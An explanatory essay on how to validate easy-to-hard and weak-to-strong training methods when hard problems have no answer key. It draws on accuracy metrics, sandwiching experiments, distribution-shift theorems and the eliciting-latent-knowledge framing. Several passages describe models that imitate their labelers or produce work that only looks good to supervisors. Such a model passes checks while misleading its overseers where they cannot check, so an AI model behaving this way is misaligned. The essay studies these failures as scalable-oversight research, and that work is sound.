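# Validating easy-to-hard methods when the hard problems have no answer key

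## What validation requires and which labels are missing

Easy-to-hard generalization occurs when a machine-learning model supervised only on easier problems performs well on hard ones. AI safety researchers study it because they expect AI systems to take on work that people cannot grade reliably, and training on work that people can grade is one of the few options left. Validating an easy-to-hard method means confirming that the model's answers to the hard problems are right. That is difficult because nobody has a reliable list of the right answers, which is also why the method is attractive.

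In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework on which much of particle physics rests, has a sound mathematical foundation. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the proof runs to 1,147 pages, and OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Suppose it turned to a second model, trained to mark proofs in school mathematics, where teachers know which proofs are right. This model gives the right verdict on 97% of new school exercises, and it labels the 1,147-page proof correct. The committee would then need to know how accurate the model is on proofs of this kind, but no collection of such proofs with trustworthy verdicts exists.

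### Training without hard labels, and testing without them

Supervision is the information people give a model about which outputs are good. Its simplest form is a set of labels, each an answer attached to one problem (for the committee, "correct" or "incorrect" attached to a proof). The ground truth is the correct answer to a problem, whether or not anyone knows it. An answer key is the recorded set of answers used to score a test, and it can contain mistakes. Developers usually train the model on some of their labeled problems and keep the rest as a held-out test, because a model that has already seen the answers can score well from memory.

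An ordinary held-out test contains problems much like those in the training set, but studies of easy-to-hard generalization deliberately test on harder ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave language models easy questions to learn from, such as high-school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as college science. The models usually did nearly as well as when they learned from hard questions, though *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes an ongoing debate over how far that finding extends.

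In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) built something closer to the committee's imaginary marker. They trained a reward model (a model that scores the solutions another model proposes) on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They then used its scores to choose among proposed solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. The harder problems appeared in training without solutions, which Sun and colleagues likened to having open problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, including Yang–Mills.

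The likeness holds for training but not for testing. Sun and colleagues scored their models with the answer key to the Level 5 problems, but nobody has a key to the open Millennium problems. Easy-to-hard methods address the difficulty of training without hard labels. Testing without hard labels is a separate difficulty, though discussions of these methods often conflate the two. A method can completely solve the training difficulty and still leave its users with no way to find out that it has.

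*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes the labels used for training from those used for validation. It compares methods that train on labeled easy examples, unlabeled hard examples, or both, and scores the results against held-out ground-truth labels. It notes that such labels would not be available for real tasks beyond human capability. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that someone who cannot evaluate performance on the true task cannot directly measure generalization to it.

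A method's target problems are the hard problems that someone means to use it on and that have no reliable labels. Checkable problems are problems that people can label reliably, alone or with expert help. When researchers report that an easy-to-hard method worked, they have tested it on a stand-in, which is a labeled set of checkable problems used in place of the target problems.

Weak-to-strong supervision, a close relative of easy-to-hard training, keeps the hard problems in the training set and accepts unreliable labels for them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) used a small language model to stand in for humans supervising a system more capable than themselves. They trained the small model on ground-truth labels, had it label fresh examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those partly wrong labels. The student consistently did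 better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues established this by scoring both models against ground-truth labels, but they concede in a footnote that such labels would be missing in the setting they ultimately care about.

Researchers can also use hard labels when choosing between methods. A researcher who tries ten versions of a method and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test labels, even if none of the ten trained on them. Burns and colleagues compared methods against ground truth during development, but held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents invent weak-to-strong methods and removed all training and test labels from the agents' working environment. The agents could still submit predictions to a remote server for scoring as often as they liked. Such a server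 couldn't score predictions on the target problems, because those have no labels.

### Four reasons a label can be missing

What can replace a label depends on why it is missing. Some labels simply cost too much. An expert could supply them given enough hours, or could run an expensive experiment to find the answer, and both situations appear among the kinds of hardness that Hase and colleagues list. This is the mildest case for validation, since a test usually needs far fewer labels than training does. A panel of experts can label a few hundred of the problems, drawn at random, and the model's score on that sample estimates its accuracy on the rest. With 400 problems and a score near 70%, the standard error is a little over two percentage points. The draw has to be random, because experts who choose for themselves may well finish the easier problems first. (Strictly, such problems turn out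 to be checkable ones with a high price.)

Checking answers can still take more expert time than is available. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts that claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem counts as believed only after people have read it, criticized it and absorbed it into their working culture, and that the human attention this takes is strictly limited. Their complaint is about the purpose of mathematics more broadly, but the limit on attention also matters for testing. Mathematicians who could never referee all 722 manuscripts might manage a random sample of 30, which would give a rough error rate.

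Buying more labels helps less when experts dispute the answer. Hase and colleagues describe problems on which people of similar expertise disagree while agreeing that an objective solution exists. Bowkis and colleagues use "fuzzy" for tasks without clear evaluation criteria, such as deciding what a research paper implies. A majority vote will turn such a dispute into an answer key, but the majority can be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that physicists widely accepted in the 19th century. A model's score against a panel of physicists in 1880 would have measured how well it predicted their beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

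Validation can avoid the vote by using constructed problems, whose makers fix the answer in advance, or old disputes that later evidence has settled. Both test the model only on questions close to the live dispute. Consistency checks test whether a model's answers obey a logical relation that correct answers must obey, so they can expose some errors without anyone having to take a side. Some questions may have no ground truth. Canavan and colleagues mixed normative political claims into a set of mathematics solutions and wanted methods to give the political claims intermediate truth scores. Those claims had no correct label for substitute evidence to recover.

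Other labels will arrive later, because an experiment is still running, a forecast has not come due, or referees are still reading. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts on October 7, one day after release, because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Each withdrawal gave a manuscript a label it lacked at release. Researchers can record a model's answers now and score them when the labels arrive. They can shorten the wait by using questions that people have answered since the model's training data ended, and Bowkis and colleagues propose testing on completed research projects from after that cutoff. None of this helps someone who has to act before the labels arrive. Late labels also arrive unevenly, because a refuted proof gets a clear label, while a proof that nobody has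 faulted may be right or may just be unread.

Labels that no human effort could produce are the hardest to replace. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to problems for which almost no amount of work yields reliable labels, such as unsolved scientific questions. Burns and colleagues imagine people being unable to tell whether a million lines of complicated code written by a model are safe to run. A label oracle, a source of labels more accurate than the people whose supervision is being tested, can supply some of the missing labels. In mathematics, the obvious candidate is Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release have a Lean version.

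When no oracle exists, researchers can still construct problems with known answers, run consistency checks and examine the model's internal activations. None of these methods measures accuracy on the target problems. To draw conclusions about the target problems, researchers also need a bridging assumption, which says that performance on checkable problems carries over to the target ones. For example, they might assume that the model treats proofs it knows people cannot check the same way it treats proofs they can.

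It is often unclear whether a label is late or unobtainable. The right specialists may be able to check the Yang–Mills proof with some months of patient work, or they may not be able to check it at all. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed an earlier OpenAI proof, 166 pages on the equations of fluid flow, was technically correct, but that they had so far understood very little from it. A committee in that position has to choose its substitute evidence before it knows whether it will ever get the label.

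### Two measures and the labels they need

Researchers often report results in this field as a fraction of a gap. Hase and colleagues use the supervision gap recovered (SGR), the share of the gain from training on hard labels that training on easy labels also achieves:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

The supervision gap recovered (SGR) is the accuracy gain from training on easy labels divided by the gain from training on hard labels. Both gains are measured on hard test problems, relative to the model's accuracy with no supervision. Suppose the model gets 40% with no supervision, 64% with easy labels and 70% with hard labels. Easy labels add 24 points and hard labels add 30, so the SGR is 24/30, or 80%.

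Burns and colleagues use the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between a weak supervisor and a fully supervised strong model that the weakly supervised strong model closes:

PGR = (Student − Weak supervisor) / (Ceiling − Weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on ground-truth labels. If the weak supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 69% and the ceiling is 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 9/15, or 0.6.

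The two measures use different baselines, so their results can differ considerably. If the strong model in the PGR example would have scored 68% with no supervision, the weak labels added one point out of a possible seven, about 14%, although the PGR is still 0.6. Hase and colleagues chose the unsupervised model as their baseline with this situation in mind.

Either ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If the unsupervised model scores 66%, the easy-trained one 68% and the hard-trained one 70%, the SGR is 50%, and one more point for the easy-trained model raises it to 75%. In the earlier example, an extra point would have moved it by about three percentage points. An easy-trained model can also score above the supposed ceiling. Sun and colleagues decided against reporting either measure because theirs sometimes beat models trained on every level of difficulty. In one comparison,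 on a test covering all five levels, the easy-trained model scored 42.4% and the fully trained one 41.6%.

A more basic obstacle for target problems is that both formulas require hard labels. Accuracy is the fraction of problems on which a model's answer matches the label, and each formula contains three distinct accuracies on the hard problems, so computing either one requires a labeled hard test set. It also requires a second set of hard labels to train the "Hard" model in SGR or the ceiling model in PGR. If experts can label only a few hundred problems, they may have enough labels to score the easy-trained model but too few to train a ceiling, in which case they can measure that model's accuracy but cannot compute its SGR. With no hard labels, they cannot compute any of the terms. Even the claim that easy training raised accuracy from 40% to 64%, which needs no ceiling, depends on the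 test labels.

These quantities are hard to estimate without labels. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) proposes estimating a model's performance on unlabeled data, which cannot be computed directly, with an evaluator trained on a pool of other models. Among the difficulties it lists is target data that differ substantially from the source data, as they do when moving from easy problems to hard ones. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers a metric that correlates strongly with the student's performance and is computed without labels from the internal representations of the weak and strong models. The metric looks useful for choosing between supervisors, but establishing the correlation required labels to measure the errors of many students, each paired with a different weak model. When the metric is used to predict performance on target problems, the evidence for its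 accuracy comes entirely from problems with an answer key.

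## Why results on checkable problems do not settle the matter alone

The committee with the 1,147-page proof could defend its marker with an argument like this:

1. The marker gives accurate verdicts on school proofs.
2. The Yang–Mills proof resembles school proofs in every respect that affects the marker's accuracy.
3. Therefore the marker's verdict on the Yang–Mills proof is probably accurate.

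Any inference from stand-in problems to target problems takes this form. Ordinary testing can establish the first line, since a few thousand fresh exercises would be enough to estimate the 97% figure to within a fraction of a point. The second line, the resemblance premise, is the most general kind of bridging assumption.

School proofs and the Yang–Mills proof are both chains of steps, and each step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. They differ in length, in subject and in whether a schoolteacher could follow them. To find out directly whether these differences affect the marker's accuracy, the committee would have to check its marking of long research proofs against trustworthy verdicts. Those verdicts are the labels the committee lacks. If it had them, it could use them to score the marker and would not need the argument.

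Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe the same difficulty in training. Suppose developers want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. People cannot reliably grade such designs, so the developers train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks look alike because both involve predicting how models behave. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model learns to predict the results of bad tests, and the developers have no direct way to find out. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either learn enough about generalization to predict it, which would support the resemblance premise without a direct test, or get better at grading the true task, which would supply the missing labels.

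Researchers can also test the premise indirectly, by treating some problems that people can check as if they couldn't. Hase and colleagues tested models on college science questions after giving them much easier examples in the prompt. They measured the supervision gap recovered (SGR), which is the share of the improvement from college-level examples that easier examples also produce. It fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* ranked questions by how thousands of language models had done on them, rather than by human judgments of difficulty, and found that generalization across levels was often limited.

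Experiments like these measure how well a method generalizes across gaps in difficulty between checkable problems. Applying the results to target problems requires the resemblance premise again, this time for gaps instead of problems: we have to assume that the gap between college science and unsolved science is like the gap between eighth grade and college. Hase and colleagues could test only on questions that people had already labeled reliably, which is why they warned about unsolved scientific questions.

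### Two models with the same score

A model can score perfectly on checkable problems either by answering truthfully or by answering as its labelers would. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces this distinction with a story about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera and want to train a "reporter" to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can supply reliable labels only for simple situations, where the video clearly shows what happened.

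One reporter they might get, the direct translator, answers from the AI's own information about the vault. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. The two give different answers if a thief has swapped the diamond for a convincing fake. In the simple situations they behave identically, so the training score gives no reason to prefer either. (Mistakes in the training labels make things worse, because a reporter that copies the mistakes then scores higher than a truthful one.)

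Bayes' rule shows how much a test can help to tell them apart:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (probability of the results if the model is truthful / probability of the results if it imitates the labelers)

If the labelers are right on every checkable item, a truthful model and a model that imitates the labelers both give the correct answer with probability 1. The likelihood ratio between them is 1 for each item, and it's still 1 after a million items. The test therefore shouldn't change anyone's odds between the two, whether they started at even or at ten to one against the truthful model. It does count against other possibilities, such as a model that guesses.

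Labelers who make mistakes can change this, provided that someone better wrote the answer key. Suppose the labelers would get 20% of the items wrong and experts hold the key. The truthful model still matches the key every time, while the imitator matches it with probability 0.8. After 20 correct answers in a row, the ratio is:

1 / 0.8^20 ≈ 87

Someone who started at even odds should now favor the truthful model by about 87 to 1. This assumes that a truthful model never errs and that the imitator's errors are independent. If the truthful model gets 5% of items wrong, the ratio falls to (0.95/0.8)^20, or about 31. If all 20 items depend on one idea, which the labelers have an 80% chance of understanding, then 20 correct answers are no stronger evidence than one, and the ratio is 1.25.

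Even the full 87 to 1 only compares the truthful model with one that imitates the labelers whose errors we assumed. A model that answers as the experts would also matches the experts' key every time, so the test cannot separate it from the truthful model. If each of the three models starts with a one-third chance, the 20 correct answers cut the labeler-imitator's chance to about 0.6% and leave the truthful model and the expert-imitator at just under 50% each.

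Christiano and colleagues reach the same point by trying to improve the labels. They imagine a person who operates the vault, deliberately tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what happened. If there are a hundred software flaws a person could think of exploiting, the operator might use one the watchers never consider, and a reporter that imitates the watchers would get that case wrong. A reporter that reasons as well as a person possibly could would check for all hundred flaws and get it right. It would still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

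They then imagine giving the operator AI assistants that help people understand more of the world. This rules out the reporter that relies on unaided human understanding, but another reporter could rely on the best understanding people can reach with that help. Better labels can rule out reporters that imitate weaker judges, but not one that imitates whoever supplied the labels.

None of this shows that training is likely to produce an imitator. Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases, and find it plausible at first sight that a model would learn to translate its own understanding directly. But when both kinds of model would produce the same test results, the odds between them depend entirely on our prior beliefs, including those about which kind training tends to produce.

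### What the formal results rule out

The calculation compares only a few models, but there are general theorems about the same difficulty. It arises under distribution shift, when the problems a model is used on differ statistically from the ones that have labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that complete statistical knowledge of the labeled problems and of the unlabeled target problems is not enough to determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the target problems. Determining it also requires an assumption about the shift strong enough to settle how the target labels depend on the problems, and in that sense finding the accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible predictor.

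Suppose the committee's marker grades 100 research proofs that nobody can check, passing 60 and failing 40. Its accuracy is 100% if the 60 are correct and the 40 contain errors, and 0% if the reverse is true. The school proofs, their labels, the text of the research proofs and the marker's verdicts are the same in both cases, so any procedure that estimates accuracy from this material must give the same estimate in both. An estimate of 97% would be off by 3 points in the first case and by 97 points in the second.

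The text of a proof determines whether the proof is correct, so one of the two cases is logically impossible. But the committee can't check the proof, so it can't rule out either case.

The usual way to avoid the impossibility is to assume covariate shift, which means that the mix of problems changes but the relation between a problem and its label stays the same. Suppose the marker's 97% came from a test that was 80% algebra, on which it scored 99%, and 20% geometry, on which it scored 89%. If a new batch is 30% algebra and 70% geometry, we can reweight the two scores and predict an accuracy of 92%. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and it can work well without any labels from the new batch.

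The assumption also requires every kind of problem in the new batch to appear in the labeled set. Each kind is weighted by its frequency in the new batch divided by its frequency in the labeled set, so a kind with no labeled examples would mean dividing by zero. Proofs meet the other half of the assumption, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who reads it, but they fail this half because the labeled school exercises include nothing like a 1,147-page research proof.

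We could make the two sets overlap by describing proofs more coarsely, say by the length of their longest step. We would then have to assume that nothing omitted from the description affects the marker's accuracy. Garg and colleagues give a general version of this fix, in which some summary of the problem contains everything needed to predict the label. For target problems, testing whether a particular summary is sufficient is as hard as testing the resemblance premise.

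Overlap alone isn't enough either. Suppose half of all school proofs are correct, and that 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones are neatly laid out. A neat proof then has an 80% chance of being correct, and an untidy one a 20% chance. Now suppose 68% of a new batch is neat. If those chances still hold, about 61% of the batch is correct. If instead the same shares of correct and incorrect proofs are neat as before, 80% of the batch must be correct. A marker that passes every proof would therefore score about 61% or 80%, depending on which assumption holds. Garg and colleagues use a continuous version of this example to show that no single method of estimating accuracy can work under both assumptions.

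Shai Ben-David and several groups of co-authors proved related results about learning across a shift. The best known, from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounds the error on target problems. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is:

target error ≤ error on labeled problems + ½ × divergence + λ

The divergence measures how different the two sets of problems are, as far as the class of models under consideration can distinguish them, and researchers can estimate it without labels. λ (lambda) is the lowest sum of the errors on both sets that any one model in the class achieves. If the error on labeled problems is 3%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 2%, the target error is at most 15%. But λ includes an error rate on the target problems, so calculating it requires target labels. The theorem is therefore useful only to someone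 who has some other reason to believe that λ is small.

Using a very flexible class of models does not avoid the difficulty either. If the class contains two models that agree on every school proof and disagree on every research proof, half the divergence reaches its maximum of 1, and the bound then allows any target error up to 100%.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that the covariate shift assumption alone is too weak to guarantee successful learning. They also found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available training data, where reweighting the labeled examples greatly improves learning on one task and badly damages it on the other. Making easy and hard problems look alike inside a model does not solve this problem because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, matching the inputs cannot create labels in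 regions where the labeled data contain no information.

These theorems do not rule out methods that usually work. Garg and colleagues proposed one that uses labeled problems to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy. The method then estimates accuracy on new problems as the share of answers above the same threshold. Across several image and language datasets, it predicted accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods. Garg and colleagues could verify this because they had labels for the shifted data, and they acknowledge that the method must fail under some shifts. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers still study performance estimation mainly under strong assumptions about where the shift originates. Given the theorems, anyone who estimates an easy-to-hard method's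 accuracy on target problems should be able to name the assumption behind the estimate.

### Whether this is just ordinary induction

One objection is that this argument would count against every prediction, since all predictions go beyond the evidence for them. David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that past regularities cannot show, without circular reasoning, that regularities will continue. People rely on induction anyway, and they are usually right to. Perhaps a long record of success on checkable problems deserves the same trust.

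I think the objection is right about the form of the argument but leaves out how the sample came about. The day a physicist stops measuring a constant has nothing to do with the constant's value. In easy-to-hard work, the supervisor's ability determines where the sample ends, because a problem counts as checkable only if people can judge it. A model that has learned to predict people's judgments will go wrong where those judgments do, which is roughly where reliable labels run out. The sample therefore ends close to where that model's answers would begin to differ from a truthful model's.

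A model's good results on checkable problems might not continue on problems that humans can't check. There is an obvious reason the pattern might break, which there isn't for tomorrow's sunrise. Developers trained the model on human judgments, so it may have learned to reproduce them. But if it has learned to check each step separately, it might continue past the limit of human checking without any trouble.

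Mistakes on checkable problems are also easier to correct later. People will know by the next day whether a forecast about tomorrow was wrong, but they may never discover a wrong verdict on a proof that nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues credit scientific progress largely to repeated testing, which has often exposed errors of judgment, though more effectively in physics than in psychology. They argue that research on whether advanced AI is safe has no comparable way to correct itself safely, because people might discover a mistaken assessment only after deploying a dangerous system.

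The best defense of easy-to-hard methods is that extrapolation is sound when we understand the mechanism. We trust a calculator to multiply two twelve-digit numbers, though few people could do it by hand without a mistake. Engineers know that its circuits apply the same rules for carrying digits to long numbers as to short ones, and they know how many digits the circuits can handle. A device that only stored the answers to every short multiplication would pass the same short tests but fail on long ones. An engineer could tell the two devices apart by inspecting their circuits, but not from their scores on the short tests.

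This answer seems correct to me. It means that to support the resemblance premise without hard labels, researchers would need reason to think that a model handles hard problems by the same process that makes it right on easy ones. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that training on easy questions may encourage a model to answer from an internal representation of truthfulness that does not vary with difficulty. That would explain their scores, but so would a representation of what well-informed people believe, as long as those people were right about the test questions.

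## Expert-labeled hard problems used as stand-ins

Specialists can check many research proofs that schoolteachers cannot, and that difference makes a test possible. Researchers treat the less able group as the supervisors and keep the specialists' verdicts for scoring. The specialist-labeled problems form an expert tier, the hardest part of a stand-in, and nobody trains on them. For the committee's marker the steps would be:

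1. Choose supervisors whose ability has a known limit. Schoolteachers label school proofs reliably and research proofs badly.
2. Have specialists label some hard problems, say 400 research proofs, and lock the labels away.
3. Train the marker on the teachers' labels, and make every other choice (which version to keep, when to stop training) without the specialists' verdicts.
4. Settle on a final version, open the labels and score it once.

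The score means little without the teachers' own accuracy on the same 400 proofs and the model's accuracy before the teachers trained it. If the teachers get 60%, the untrained model 75% and the trained model 76%, the trained model is much more accurate than its teachers, but their labels raised its accuracy by only one percentage point.

Scoring once matters because every look at the labels is a chance to select on luck. If ten versions are equally good, each with a true accuracy near 70%, and their chance errors on the 400 proofs are independent, the best of the ten will score about 3.5 points above its true accuracy on average. (Versions tested on the same proofs usually share some of their luck, so the real inflation tends to be smaller.)

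Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a version of this design in her 2021 post *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of a less capable and a more capable group of people. In one of her examples, expert software engineers train a model to write short programs, and people who cannot code then try to train one that performs equally well.

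In the comments on Cotra's post, one reader objected to judging such projects entirely by human feedback, since a model can learn to produce work that looks good to its supervisors without being good. The discussion also produced a stricter rule, that experts should take no part in training. Experts kept out of training can then catch work that only looks good to the supervisors, unless it would fool the experts too.

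### The first experiment with people

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work on the model until they are convinced it performs well, and experts then evaluate the result. In the outer loop, researchers revise the technique and start again. The aim is a technique that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, without expert feedback, because people facing target problems will have no experts to ask. If a technique succeeds only on the eighth attempt, a good technique exists, but non-experts might not have known to choose it on their own.

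Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter chat model. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions that run up to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes, so even competent readers were non-experts on it. Participants could question the model however they liked.

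| | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People using the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People scored higher with the model than they or the model did alone, but lower than the experts. The samples were small. People answered only 100 questions in each condition, so the 78.0% has a standard error of about four points, and their results come from four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues had recruited five per task but left out the best participant in each group. One had scored 84% on MMLU without help, and the other 89% on QuALITY. Both outscored the model, so they weren't non-experts in the required sense. Leaving them out also made it harder to see cases in which the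 model's help is useless.

Showing participants the correct answer after each question was a bigger departure from the design. It probably taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work. But it spared them the hardest part of the job, deciding without an answer key whether a method is reliable enough to use.

That decision might have gone wrong if it had been based on their confidence. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. People working on target problems would have only the confidence to go on, with no answer key to show that it overstated accuracy, as it did here by 18 points on MMLU.

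### Restricting the labels instead of the people

Hase and colleagues use easy questions with the ordinary labels from existing datasets, restricting only the questions' difficulty. They don't simulate a weak supervisor, so their results show what easy labels can teach a model, but not how well a person of limited ability can supervise one.

The experiments used four datasets. ARC contains American school science questions for grades 3 to 8, and a subset of MMLU contains high-school and college questions in mathematics and science. StrategyQA has yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K has grade-school math word problems. Six of the seven measures of hardness were based on human notions of difficulty: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh, minimum description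 length, was based on models. By this measure, a question counts as harder when several smaller models, trained on increasing amounts of data, give its correct answer a low probability.

The models had from 7 billion to about 70 billion parameters and learned from the labels in three ways. One method put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. The other two used 160 examples, either to train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations or to train the model itself further (fine-tuning).

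Easy labels usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the supervision gap, the improvement that hard labels would have brought. These are the results on hard questions for Llama-2-70B, a model from Meta, with examples in the prompt:

| Dataset | Easy training examples | Hard test questions | Number of test questions | Supervision gap recovered (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 1,588 | 96% ± 10 |
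| ARC | Expert rating 1 | Expert rating 3 | 1,588 | 98% ± 36 |
| ARC | Simpler thinking skills | More complex thinking skills | 1,588 | 100% ± 20 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 603 | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 steps | 4–5 steps | 427 | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 333 | 79% ± 60 |

The intervals outside ARC are very wide. The StrategyQA interval runs from −21% to 165%, so this result alone is compatible with easy examples having no benefit. The intervals are wide partly because labeled hard questions are scarce even in popular datasets, and partly because the measure divides by the gain from hard labels, which can be small. Testing on questions of all difficulties narrowed the StrategyQA interval to 87% ± 32, but that test includes the easy questions. The general claim rests more on similar results across datasets, models and training methods than on any single result.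 Recovery fell when the difficulty gap widened to training on third-grade examples and testing on college questions, and Hase and colleagues concluded that performance "may begin to decline" when the gap is large enough.

Ten school science questions can't teach a model college chemistry. Hase and colleagues think the examples instead draw out knowledge the model already has. They also checked whether the examples merely showed the model what form an answer should take. Trivially simple questions in the same format did not reproduce the pattern, since accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples. If their explanation is right, easy labels will help on target problems only where the model already has the ability to solve them.

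In another comparison, where 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong, a classifier trained on the easy MMLU questions did better on the hard questions than one trained on the hard questions themselves. This is a practical reason to train on easy questions even when some hard labels exist.

Memorized answers could explain some of this result. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the test questions were in the models' pretraining data, and one model, Qwen-72B, appeared to have trained on StrategyQA. If a model has memorized the answers to hard questions, easy examples may elicit them as well as hard examples would, which pushes the recovered share toward 100%. Target problems have no published answers to memorize. Hase and colleagues recommended using tests that are private or newer than the models' training data.

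### "Hard" is not one ordering

The seven measures often rated different questions as hard, and the correlations between them were fairly low. For example, a long question may need only simple recall. Still, accuracy generally fell as questions got harder by each measure, so each one captured some part of difficulty.

Kordi and colleagues, in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared human measures with a ranking taken from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each dataset. They used item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty β:

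probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and raising its ability by one unit increases that to about 73%. Fitting the formula to all the recorded answers gives every question a difficulty score.

Most human measures were nearly unrelated to these scores. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on MATH's competition problems. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH, though both are mathematics datasets.

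A stand-in can look much more reassuring than it is when the questions people find hard are not the ones the model finds hard. Suppose people find half the questions in a set hard, and the model also finds half of them hard, whether or not people do. If the model gets 90% of its easy questions and 50% of its hard ones right, its accuracy is 70% both on the questions people find easy and on those they find hard. A researcher who sorts by human difficulty would see no decline, but if the target problems are hard for both people and the model, the model will get only half of them right.

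Human difficulty determines which labels are missing, so Hase and colleagues considered it more realistic than a ranking based on models. But model difficulty better predicts where the model will make mistakes. A stand-in for the Yang–Mills proof should be hard for both humans and the model, and researchers can check this by reporting accuracy against both measures of difficulty.

### What newer experiments changed

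Kordi and colleagues then sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten equal groups by how hard models found them. They trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the others. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, training on the easiest group helped with neighboring groups, but performance deteriorated on the harder half. On some datasets, training on a distant group left the model worse than before. Training produced almost no gains on any part of ARC, and on GSM8K it produced moderate gains for Qwen but few for Llama. Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier work, including that of Hase and colleagues, may have overestimated generalization because it used human measures of difficulty and only two or three broad levels.

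The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* reports how much each model's accuracy changed from before training, and omits the cases in which the training and test groups are the same. It therefore provides no model trained on hard problems to compare with on the same questions. The models had already been tuned to follow instructions, and hard labels might also have added little. If so, easy labels could have helped as much as hard ones, and their small gain is not a failure to generalize.

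Several of the groups were also small. ARC had 1,170 questions, or 117 per group, and another dataset had about 76 per group. MMLU-Pro had about 1,200 per group, so its results deserve the most weight, and they show a decline as the gap grows.

Results also depend on how the model learns. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, models learned by imitating answers. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own good attempts. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Qwen models trained on 802 easier planning problems improved on harder ones with every training method except plain imitation. A form of reinforcement learning produced the best results.

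*OMEGA* (2025) reports a more limited success in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on problems at levels 1 and 2 consistently raised accuracy at level 3, but the gains leveled off on more complex problems, even when training covered levels 1 to 4. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained on easier levels failed to generalize to harder ones, while models trained on the hardest levels kept their ability on easy problems.

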